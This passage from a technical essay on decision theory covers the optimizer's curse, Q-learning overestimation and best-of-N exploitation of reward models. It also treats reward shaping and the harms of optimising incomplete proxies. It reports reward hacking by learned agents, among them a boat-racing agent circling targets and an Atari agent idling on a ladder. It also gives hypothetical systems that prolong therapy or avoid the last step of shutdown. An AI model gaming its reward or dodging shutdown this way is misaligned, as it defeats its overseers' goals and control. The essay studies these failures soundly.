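$$\mathbb{E}[\mu\mid V]=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m).$$

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the correction moves every estimate toward the prior mean, and it moves noisy estimates further.

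Suppose the drone's operator knows from experience that the utilities of new routes have mean 0 and variance 25. One route has an estimated utility of 10, based on hundreds of flights, with a noise variance of 1. Another has an estimate of 12, based on a handful of flights, with a noise variance of 100. The corrected estimates are

$$\frac{25}{26}\times 10\approx 9.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{25}{125}\times 12=2.4.$$

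The drone should take the first route, although the second has the higher raw estimate. The second route has only about a 6 percent chance of being better. Its raw estimate would have to exceed 48 before the drone should prefer it.

Choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate does not lead to disappointment on average. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that popularised the remedy, objected that it should, because the correction only produces a new batch of estimates with its own maximum. However, the corrected estimates are right on average given the raw estimates, whereas the raw ones are right on average only given the true values, which the agent doesn't know. The agent's choice depends only on the raw estimates, so choosing the highest corrected one introduces no new bias. With three options and a prior and noise that both have variance 1, the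 winning raw estimate averages 1.20. The correction halves it to 0.60, which is also what the winning option is worth on average.

### When disappointment is harmless

An agent that overestimates an option's value seems to lose nothing by it if it still picks the best option. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to choose treatments from randomised experiments, accordingly treats overstating the chosen option's value and choosing the wrong option as separate problems, each with its own best correction.

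The objection holds when all the options share one prior and their estimates are equally noisy. The correction then multiplies every estimate's distance from $m$ by the same fraction, so the ranking doesn't change.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the agent can do worse than choosing at random. In an example from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, five actions are worth \$10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of \$2. Five others are worth −\$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of \$100. The highest estimate among the bad actions averages about \$96. The agent picks a bad action about 90 percent of the time, so its choices are worth about −\$17 on average, compared with −\$5 for random choices.

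Differences in the prior can also reverse a choice. Suppose two options have estimated utilities of 12 and 10. Both estimates have a noise variance of 25 and both priors have a variance of 25, but the prior mean is 0 for the first option and 10 for the second. The corrected estimates are 6 and 10, so the second option now ranks higher.

Unequal noise is common, because many agents have an option whose utility they know almost exactly, such as stopping to ask a person. Suppose asking is worth 0.5 and the alternatives are Smith and Winkler's three options, all worth 0. The agent should always ask. But in 67 percent of cases at least one of the three estimates exceeds 0.5, and an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate then acts instead of asking. Adding more options worth 0 makes it ask less often.

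### The prior has to be sound

The correction depends on the agent knowing the prior and the noise. If the drone believes the noise variance of its estimate of 12 is 1 instead of 100, it lowers the estimate only to 11.5 and takes the wrong route. A prior that is much too wide has the same effect. With a prior variance of 10,000, the corrected estimates are 10.0 and 11.9, almost the same as the raw ones. Arbital warns that a search over a very wide range of options tends to find those for which the prior or the variance estimates are badly wrong.

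One can often estimate the prior from the options themselves. If the raw estimates of many similar options have a variance of 125, and 100 of that is noise, the true values must have a variance of about 25. Hierarchical Bayesian models take a similar approach. Both Smith and Winkler's paper and a 2007 paper on the same problem in multilevel decision trees use them, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of the 2007 paper's authors.

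Meta faces this problem when it runs many experiments and launches the changes that look best. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Meta researchers Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. Their method therefore adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. In a later version of the paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that the method reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

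### Noise in a decision tree

An agent that evaluates a decision tree takes a maximum at every choice node, so the optimizer's curse can occur at several levels of the tree. At a chance node, the agent takes an average instead. If the node has $n$ equally likely outcomes whose estimates have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. But averaging does not reduce a bias that all the estimates share. For example, if four estimates are each too high by 0.85 on average, their mean is also too high by 0.85 on average.

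Suppose every end point of a tree is worth 0, every estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1, and each choice node has three branches. In one version of the tree, the choices follow one another directly. In the other, a chance node with four equally likely outcomes separates each choice from the next.

| Levels of choice | Estimate at the root, choices only | Estimate at the root, with chance nodes |
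|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.28 |

Three levels of choice without chance nodes amount to picking the best of 27 end points. Chance nodes average the estimates, which leaves less noise for the next maximum to select from. As the tree gets deeper, the estimate then levels off at about 1.35 and does not fall back toward 0.

These figures assume independent errors, but an evaluation function's errors may be correlated. If it overrates every position with an extra piece, and the agent keeps the extra piece whatever the dice show, all the outcomes of the roll share the error and averaging doesn't reduce it. If the function overrates every branch of a choice node by the same amount, the estimate is too high but the choice is unaffected. Opponents' moves bias the estimate downward, because taking the minimum over their options tends to select estimates that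 are too low.

Another reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends that a planner with time left also check its highest-rated move before playing it. Monte Carlo tree search does some of this automatically, because it runs more simulations of an overrated move, and these bring the move's average down.

### Overestimation in Q-learning

The best-documented case of noise passing through repeated maxima is Q-learning, a method that learns the values of actions in a Markov decision process from experience. It stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves that estimate part of the way toward the target

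$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received and $s'$ is the next state. The target contains a maximum over noisy estimates, so it tends to be too high. The inflated value then enters the targets for earlier states.

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described the problem in 1993. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt used a simulated roulette table to show how large it can get. The learner could make any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away with nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, one version of Q-learning valued every bet at more than \$22. The error feeds back into every later target, so with the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, overestimating the maximum by about \$1.25 at each step would be enough to sustain such a value.

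His remedy was to keep two sets of estimates, each learned from different experience. One set picks the action that looks best, and the other supplies its value. The luck that made an action look best in the first set has no effect on its estimate in the second, so the second estimate of the chosen action's value is unbiased. It can still underestimate the best action's value, because the chosen action may not be the best. If two actions are worth 0 and 1 and each estimate has noise with standard deviation 1, the first set picks the better action 76 percent of the time, and the double estimate averages 0.76 instead of 1. In the roulette experiment, this underestimation was not significant.

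Overestimation can occur even when rewards are not random. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if $m$ actions have equal true values and the errors in their estimates add up to zero with a mean square of $C>0$, then the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With four actions and a mean square of 1, this minimum is 0.58, whatever caused the errors. They also tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on Atari games with no randomness. It consistently overestimated the value of its own play, and in two extreme cases its scores fell when the overestimation began. Because the errors varied across states and actions, they could change which action it chose.

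The modified algorithm, Double DQN, gave more accurate values and much higher scores on several games. It takes the values from an older copy of the same network rather than training a second one, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore describes it as only a partial remedy.

### Picking the best of many answers

Language-model systems often generate N answers to a question and return the one that a trained reward model scores highest. This method, called best-of-N sampling, has the problem Smith and Winkler describe, with the answers as the options. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, warns that a larger N makes it more likely that the set includes a strong answer but may also make it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

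*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-N sampling by comparing the distributions of scores for correct and incorrect answers. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for incorrect ones.

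| Answers sampled | Chance that the top-scoring answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 11% |

Correct answers score higher on average than incorrect ones, so picking the higher-scoring of two samples helps. But most of the very highest scores go to incorrect answers, so with 100 samples the system nearly always returns an incorrect one.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes to counter this with pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning under which an agent lowers its estimates of values it is unsure about. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend ordinary best-of-N sampling. They prove that, under minimal conditions on the two models, it is optimal when properly tuned and judged by win-rate, which is how often its answers win in pairwise comparisons. But win-rate does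 not measure how much better the winning answer is, so the proof is less reassuring where a few bad answers could do great harm.

The same bias affects systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the changes that score best. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models propose four rewrites at a time and adopt the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test questions. When the loops used 16 questions, their final scores exceeded their accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a smaller experiment, a newer model started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 questions, its scores in the loop rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, but its held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

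After the first round, most rewrites in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs made the instruction worse. The prior mean m for a rewrite's true gain is therefore negative, and under the shrinkage formula the loop should adopt a rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds $-m\sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\tau^2$ is the prior variance. If rewrites lose 2 points on average, with a prior variance of 9 and a noise variance of 36, that threshold is 8 points. Yet a rule of this kind did not beat simple keep-if-better over whole runs. With 16 questions, it ended 2.1 points behind, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead. The formula assumes fresh noise for each decision, but these loops used the same questions throughout. If an instruction was adopted partly because of luck on those questions, it is hard to beat on them, so keep-if-better may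 already be cautious. Hu and Tang consider this explanation plausible but did not isolate its effect.

How developers assign test questions also affects how much the winner's score overstates its accuracy. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of one Qwen model on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, with a budget of 64 questions. When each configuration got its own eight questions, the winner's score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by an average of 18.9 points. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the excess was 3.1 points. Each score was then based on more questions, and an unusually hard set lowered all the scores together. But the shared test required 512 answers instead of 64.

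Testing on fresh questions, like the double estimator, uses separate data for choosing an option and measuring it. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still as large as many of the gains. Detecting gains of a few points on these tasks would require a few hundred fresh questions, and even those would not correct a test that rewards the wrong thing.

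## What a small error in the utility function costs

How much an agent loses by maximising the wrong utility function depends on how wrong the function is. If the error is small everywhere, a short proof shows that the loss is limited.

### A limit on the loss

Write $U(a)$ for the true expected utility of an action $a$ and $\hat U(a)$ for its expected utility under the proxy. Suppose the proxy differs from the true utility by at most $\varepsilon$ on every outcome, and the agent's probabilities are correct. The two expected utilities then also differ by at most $\varepsilon$, because the error of an average is the average of the errors. Let $a^*$ be the action that is truly best and $\hat a$ the action with the highest proxy value, which the agent chooses. Then

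$$U(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat U(\hat a)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat U(a^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ U(a^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the agent preferred $\hat a$. So the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$. The same bound holds in a tree with an opponent who minimises the agent's true payoff, if we judge each policy by the payoff it guarantees, because shifting every payoff by at most $\varepsilon$ shifts their minimum by at most $\varepsilon$.

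Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove a version for agents that collect a reward at every step. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, errors of at most $\varepsilon$ per step add up to at most

$$\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^2\varepsilon+\cdots=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

and the loss is at most twice that, $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the proxy is off by at most 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible total of 100.

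No better limit on the loss is possible without further assumptions. Suppose one action is always worth 1 and another $1-2\varepsilon$, and the proxy scores both at $1-\varepsilon$. An agent that always breaks the tie in favor of the worse action loses exactly $2\varepsilon$ at every step. The agent can still lose reward when the errors are random. Suppose each proxy reward for the same two actions is too high or too low by $\varepsilon$ at random, but capped at 1. The scores then tie a quarter of the time, and an agent that always picks the worse action when they tie loses $\varepsilon/2$ per step on average, a quarter of the worst case.

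Errors in probabilities can do much more harm than errors in utility, because they can compound over many steps while errors in utility only add up. Tětek and colleagues describe an agent that earns 1 per step until something bad happens, and nothing afterwards. One action is safe and the other carries a 2 percent risk at each step, but the agent believes that both carry a 1 percent risk. It is therefore indifferent and may take the risky action every time. With $\gamma=0.99$, it then collects about a third of the 100 it could have had, although its probabilities were never off by more than 0.01.

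The paper mainly concerns agents that can rewrite themselves. A perfect maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function does not get worse over time by rewriting itself, because it only makes changes that are optimal by its own, almost correct standard. An agent that maximises imperfectly can get worse. If its initial policy falls short of the best by up to $\varepsilon$ in discounted total, its rewritten policy at step $t$ can fall short by up to $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound reaches the largest possible loss of 10 by step 45. These are worst cases, and they assume that rewriting has no direct effect on rewards or on the world.

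We can sharpen the $2\varepsilon$ limit by looking at which way the errors go. Let $e(a)=\hat U(a)-U(a)$ be the amount by which the proxy overrates an action. The same reasoning gives

$$U(a^*)-U(\hat a)\ \le\ e(\hat a)-e(a^*).$$

An error that is the same for every option therefore causes no loss. The drone that ignored the hospital overrated the ridge route by 5 and rated the valley route correctly, so it could lose at most 5. It lost 3, because the true utility was 6 for the valley and 3 for the ridge.

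All of this depends on the proxy being within $\varepsilon$ of the true utility on every outcome. If the proxy is accurate on ordinary outcomes but badly wrong on a few strange ones, $\varepsilon$ is the size of the worst error, and the agent may seek out those strange outcomes, as described in the next section.

### When an error changes the decision

An error in the utility function does no harm unless it changes the agent's choice. In the act-or-ask problem, a correct deletion is worth 1, a wrong deletion is worth $-D$, and asking is worth 0, so the agent should delete the folder when its chance $p$ of being right exceeds $t=D/(1+D)$. Suppose the designer writes $D=1$ when the true damage is 9. The agent will then delete when $p$ exceeds 0.5, instead of 0.9. It chooses wrongly only when $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.9, where it deletes the folder but should ask. At $p=0.3$ it still correctly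 asks, and at $p=0.95$ it still correctly deletes.

The true expected utility of acting is

$$p-(1-p)D=(1+D)(p-t),$$

so a mistake just below 0.9 costs almost nothing, while one just above 0.5 costs nearly 4. If the chances that the agent meets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent with the wrong threshold $t'$ loses on average

$$\left|\int_{t}^{t'}(1+D)(p-t)\,dp\right|=\frac{(1+D)(t'-t)^2}{2}.$$

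| True $D$ | $D$ as written | Chances decided wrongly | Average result with true $D$ | Average result with written $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 0.889 to 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 9 | 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.005 | −0.40 |

The loss grows with the square of the error in the threshold, so setting $D$ to 8 when it should be 9 hardly matters. Setting it to 1 when it should be 9 turns a small average gain into an average loss of 0.75 per decision, which is worse than always asking. Setting it to 9 when it should be 1 affects the same range of probabilities but reduces the average payoff by only a fifth as much (0.16 instead of 0.80), because the agent asks unnecessarily rather than causing damage. If a designer is unsure of $D$, guessing too high is therefore usually less harmful than guessing too low.

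The result depends on the assumed even spread. An agent that is nearly always more than 90 percent sure would lose almost nothing from using the wrong $D$, while one that is usually about 60 percent sure would lose about 3 per decision.

### Changes that do no harm

Some differences between proxy and true utility never change a decision, however large they are. Positive affine transformations are one kind. Another arises from reward shaping, the practice of adding smaller rewards for progress on a long task. Designers do this to speed up learning, because an agent rewarded only at the end may take a very long time to find the reward.

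If these rewards are added carelessly, the agent can end up pursuing them instead of the task. Suppose the drone's designer gives it a reward of 4 for reaching a landing pad halfway to the customer. The drone can then fly back and forth and collect another 4 on every visit. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two similar failures that happened in practice. A simulated bicycle that earned rewards for moving closer to its goal learned to circle the goal without ever arriving, and a boat-racing agent drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing its laps.

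Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem, and traced some well-known failures to rewards that lack this form. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

To see why this is harmless, add up the extra rewards over a path of $T$ steps. The potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels against what it gives up on leaving, so only the two ends of the path remain:

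$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent cannot change its starting state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy. If the process never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ approaches 0 as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. With a potential of 4 at the landing pad, 0 everywhere else and no discounting, the drone gains 4 by arriving at the pad and loses 4 by leaving in any direction, so a round trip gains it nothing.

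If the process ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is left over and changes the terminal payoff, so the potential has to be 0 at every end point. Suppose the designer instead sets it to 12 at the customer's door and 0 wherever a lost pizza lands. Without discounting, the payoffs for a hot, lukewarm and lost pizza change from 10, 6 and 0 to 22, 18 and 0. The ridge is then worth 0.8 × 22 = 17.6 and the valley 18, so the drone switches to the valley, even though the ridge is better under the original payoffs (8 against 6). Giving all end points the same nonzero potential works only without discounting. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a potential of 10 at every end point, finishing after one step adds 9 and finishing after five adds 5.9, so the drone gets a larger bonus for finishing sooner.

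Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the decision process, any other kind of change to the rewards may lead to a suboptimal policy. A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can therefore rely only on shaping and positive scaling.

If the process is known, more changes to the reward are safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in each task. An optimal policy takes a highest-valued action in every state, so a proxy can distort the values of inferior actions by any amount, provided that they stay below the value of the best action. On a day when the ridge is worth 8 to the drone, a designer could score lukewarm pizza at 7.5 instead of 6 and the drone would still take the ridge.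 But if the weather changes and the chance of a hot arrival falls to 0.7, the ridge is worth 7, and the drone with the wrong score takes the valley even though its true value is only 6.

The distinction matters most when a developer learns the reward function from data, because many reward functions can fit the same data. Skalse and colleagues consider this ambiguity harmless if all of those functions lead to the same result in the intended use. Imagine an expert pilot who takes the ridge whenever the chance of a hot arrival is 0.8. On a scale where hot is 10 and lost is 0, her flights show only that she values lukewarm pizza at 8 or less, and a million more flights in the same wind would add nothing. That is enough for a drone that flies only in that wind, but a drone that has to fly in other weather needs more information, and a few of her choices at 0.7 or 0.65 would be more useful than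 the million flights. Skalse and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that observing behaviour in several tasks reduces the ambiguity.

### Means treated as ends

Marklund and colleagues constructed a small example to show that an agent following a reward learned from human approval can fail completely to do a task even roughly as a person would. People approve of steps that lead somewhere good, so one might hope that a reward learned from their approval would at worst act as a kind of shaping, encouraging progress on the task.

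Their decision process has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability $\delta$ at each step. If it succeeds, it moves to the means state, which has a reward of $-1$ per step. From there it can stay or move to the goal state, which has a reward of $M$. After the goal state, the agent always returns to the common state. The agent should maximise its average reward per step.

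Take $M=20$ and $\delta=0.01$. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.186 per step, which is the best possible average. In general, the best average is $\delta(M-1)/(1+2\delta)$. Now suppose the proxy has the correct rewards for the common state and the goal but gives the means a reward of 1 instead of −1.

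| Policy | True average per step | Proxy average per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Go to the means and stay there | −1 | 1 |

The agent goes to the means and stays there forever, losing 1 unit of true utility per step, which is the worst any policy can do. The proxy reward doesn't have to be as high as 1 for this to happen. If it is $x$, staying earns $x$ per step and moving earns $(x+20)/102$, so the agent stays whenever $x$ exceeds 20/101, or about 0.198.

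The $2\varepsilon$ bound holds here but is too loose to be useful. The proxy is off by 2 in one state, so the bound limits the loss to 4 per step, and the sharper version limits it to 1.98. But the best policy beats the worst by only 1.19, so the agent couldn't lose more than that anyway. An error of 2 looks small because rewards range from −1 to 20, but the agent can collect the 20 only about once in 102 steps, so the averages it can achieve lie in a much narrower range. To judge whether an error is small, we have to compare it with the differences between policies. With a goal worth 1,000 and a 0.001 chance of leaving the common state, the best average is about 1, and an error of 2 is again enough to produce the worst policy, even though it is now only 0.2 percent of the range of rewards.

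Marklund and colleagues define precisely what it means to mix up means and ends. Let $V_*(s)$ be the relative value of a state, which is how much more reward an optimal agent can expect from there on than the best long-run average would give it. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates reward and value to degree $\beta$ if, up to a positive affine transformation, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. In the example with $M=20$, the means has a reward 1 lower than the common state but a value about 18.6 higher, because an agent that has reached it has escaped a wait of 100 steps.

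Their first theorem is that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, an agent that maximises the proxy gets the worst possible average of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\delta$ small enough. The proof shows that $\delta<\beta/3$ and $M>9/\beta^2$ are sufficient, but these conditions are stricter than necessary. With $M=20$ and $\delta=0.01$, a conflation of about 6 percent is enough. But the result depends heavily on how hard the goal is to reach again. If the agent has an even chance of leaving the common state at each step, the conflation has to exceed 63 percent before staying at the means looks better.

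The other two theorems show how such a proxy could arise from ordinary reward learning. Developers often show people two short stretches of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward function on the assumption that people compare only the rewards within each stretch. But people also consider where a stretch leads. Suppose they judge it by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and they compare single steps from the same starting state. The starting state contributes equally to both sides, so only the difference in value between the two next states affects the choice. The learning algorithm treats this as a difference in reward. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This makes the conflation total, and in the three-state example the agent stays at the means whenever $M$ exceeds $(1+\delta+\delta^2)/(1-\delta^2)$.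 For $\delta=0.01$ that threshold is 1.01, so the goal only has to be worth slightly more than the agent loses in getting there.

Shaping would have used the same value function safely. With $V_*$ as the potential and no discounting, the agent receives about 18.6 for reaching the means, 1.2 for reaching the goal and −19.8 for returning to the common state. These sum to 0 over a cycle, and shaping adds nothing to the true reward of −1 for staying at the means. The learned reward, however, gives the agent the value of the means every step it stays there. Marklund and colleagues note that, for a similar reason, a reward equal to the optimal advantage preserves optimal policies. The advantage measures how far an action falls short of the best one available. In experiments by other researchers, though, agents did badly with learned rewards that only approximated the advantage.

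Theorem 1 covers only a three-state example, so it doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere. Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They expect trouble wherever the agent can't return often to the states with high reward and can return easily to states with high value but below-average reward.

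The paper's best evidence comes from a 2018 experiment by other researchers, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, another agent moved left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. This case is less clear because the agent sometimes did jump and missed, so the learned reward may also have been high for near misses.

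The paper's practical examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn from transcripts to value a patient resisting a compulsion for a minute. Curing the patient would end the therapy and the reward, so the system could keep inducing one-minute successes indefinitely. In another example, people want a system to shut down, and it learns to value steps towards shutdown. It could then avoid the last step to keep taking the earlier ones. A developer who noticed either behaviour could correct it, but the system might then find another way to the same end.

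Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a more general remedy. It assumes from the start that people judge a stretch by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and it uses their choices to learn the reward and value functions separately. This addresses the mistaken assumption directly, but it has to separate the two functions very well, since the 6 percent in the example above leaves little room for error.

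### Errors about another player's payoffs

The proofs so far concern the agent's own utilities. An agent that deals with others also needs to know what they want, and a tiny error about that can lead to large losses even if the agent's own utility function is perfect.

Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed payoff of 2 or enter a deal. If it enters, the other player picks L or R. L gives the agent 5 and the other player $x$, while R gives the agent 0 and the other player 1. The agent believes that $x$ is 1.1, so it expects the other player to pick L, and it enters. In fact $x$ is 0.9, so the other player picks R and the agent gets 0 instead of 2.

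The agent lost 2 because of an error of 0.2, whereas the earlier bound would suggest, by analogy, a loss of at most 0.4. It would have lost just as much if it had believed $x$ was 1.001 when it was really 0.999, because the other player's choice flips as $x$ passes 1, and the value of entering jumps between 0 and 5. If the agent instead believed $x$ was 0.9 when it was really 1.1, it would lose 3, because it would take the sure 2 and miss the 5.

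This can't happen against an opponent whose payoffs are exactly the reverse of the agent's. Such an opponent is nearly indifferent between two moves only when the agent is too, so a wrong prediction lowers the agent's payoff only slightly. Here the other player is nearly indifferent between outcomes that differ by 5 for the agent.

If the agent treats the other player's move as a chance node, as before, the value it assigns to entering changes gradually with its estimate of $x$ instead of jumping. The agent should enter if the probability of L is above 2/5. Suppose it estimates $x$ at 1.1 and thinks the true value is normally distributed around that with standard deviation 0.2. L then has probability 69 percent, and entering is worth about 3.5. At an estimate of 0.9, the probability is 31 percent and entering is worth about 1.5. The agent will still sometimes enter and get 0.

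Economists have studied the same fragility for an analyst predicting how a game will go. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Many games have several, and theorists have proposed refinements that reject the less plausible ones. When $x$ is known to be 1.1, one equilibrium has the agent enter and the other player pick L. In another, the agent takes the sure 2 because the other player plans to pick R. Planning to pick R doesn't lower the other player's payoff if the agent never enters, but the plan isn't credible, because if the agent did enter, the other player would prefer 1.1 to 1 and pick L. The usual refinements therefore reject the second equilibrium.

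In *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* (1987 working paper, published in a journal in 1988), Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine ask whether such rejections still hold when there are small doubts about the payoffs. If the players all know the payoffs and the analyst is only slightly wrong about them, the prediction for this game changes only near $x=1$. But the players may also have doubts about each other's payoffs, and these can affect the prediction even when no player is close to indifferent.

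To apply their construction to the deal, suppose that with probability 0.999 the payoffs are as above, with $x=1.1$. With probability 0.001, L is worth 0 to the other player, and the agent gets 3 from entering whatever the other player does. Only the agent knows which version is real. Suppose also that the agent enters only in the rare version. When the other player sees this unexpected move, the probability it assigns to the rare version rises from 0.001 to 1, and it picks R. In the ordinary version the agent would therefore get 0 by entering, so it is right to take the sure 2.

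Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, for every Nash equilibrium in which the players don't randomise, arbitrarily small doubts of this kind can make each player's strategy strictly better than any alternative that would play out differently. The payoffs in the rare versions must stay within fixed bounds, which rules out tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

The construction requires the agent to know something about the other player's payoffs that the other player doesn't know. This is a strong assumption in many settings. Fudenberg and colleagues also consider doubts about payoffs when each player knows their own payoffs and has no special information about anyone else's. In the deal, the other player would then know that L is worth 1.1, and the agent could safely enter. In longer games, some implausible equilibria still survive, because one unexpected move can suggest that a player has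 unusual payoffs and will make more unexpected moves.

In 1990, Dekel and Fudenberg extended this work to predictions that assume only that the players are rational, not that they have reached an equilibrium. A common method is to delete strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, then repeat the process on what remains. They show that once players doubt their opponents' payoffs, rationality justifies only one round of this. After that, one can delete only strategies that are always worse than an alternative. In the deal, one round removes R, and entering is then clearly better than the sure 2. The argument can break down if the agent moves again after L, because the other player's choice then depends on predicting the agent. The single round is used to delete the agent's inferior options at its last move, and R can't be deleted afterward because it does no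 worse than L whenever the agent stays out.

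## What happens when a wrong utility function is optimised hard

The $2\varepsilon$ limit on the loss gives little protection when the proxy leaves out something people care about. The proxy can be badly wrong where that thing is scarce, and an agent that keeps raising the proxy tends to make that thing scarce. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) works out when such an omission leaves people worse off than they were before they used the agent.

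### Omitted goods

In their model, a person's true utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent's proxy utility depends on only some of these attributes. The agent changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy as high as possible.

Suppose a factory owner's true utility is $\ln a+\ln b$, where $a$ is output and $b$ is maintenance. The two can add up to at most 10, and maintenance can't fall below 0.01. The factory starts at (2, 2), and the owner tells the agent to maximise output alone. The agent uses up the spare resources first and then takes resources from maintenance.

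| Output $a$ | Maintenance $b$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.58 | 0.42 | 1.39 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

An owner who checked the results at an output of 8 would think the instruction had worked very well. Her utility falls back to its starting level only after 95 percent of the total increase in output, and the last 5 percent lowers it by a further 3.7 units.

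The final loss depends on how far maintenance can fall. If the minimum were one millionth, true utility would end at −11.5. With no minimum above zero, true utility would fall without limit. If the minimum were 1, the agent would stop at (9, 1), and the owner would still be better off than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy can make true utility arbitrarily low. The condition is that, for every level of true utility, the set of feasible outcomes at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of true utility, the agent will end up below that level, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so the condition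 is necessary as well as sufficient. It is met, for example, when each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, each extra unit uses at least some fixed minimum of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

The factory has diminishing returns of this kind. If the owner's true utility were $a+b$ instead, taking resources from maintenance would not lower it, because she would gain a unit of $a$ for every unit of $b$ she lost. The agent would produce the same lopsided factory, but her true utility would be 10, the highest possible. So leaving a good out of the utility function does harm because that good becomes more valuable as it gets scarce.

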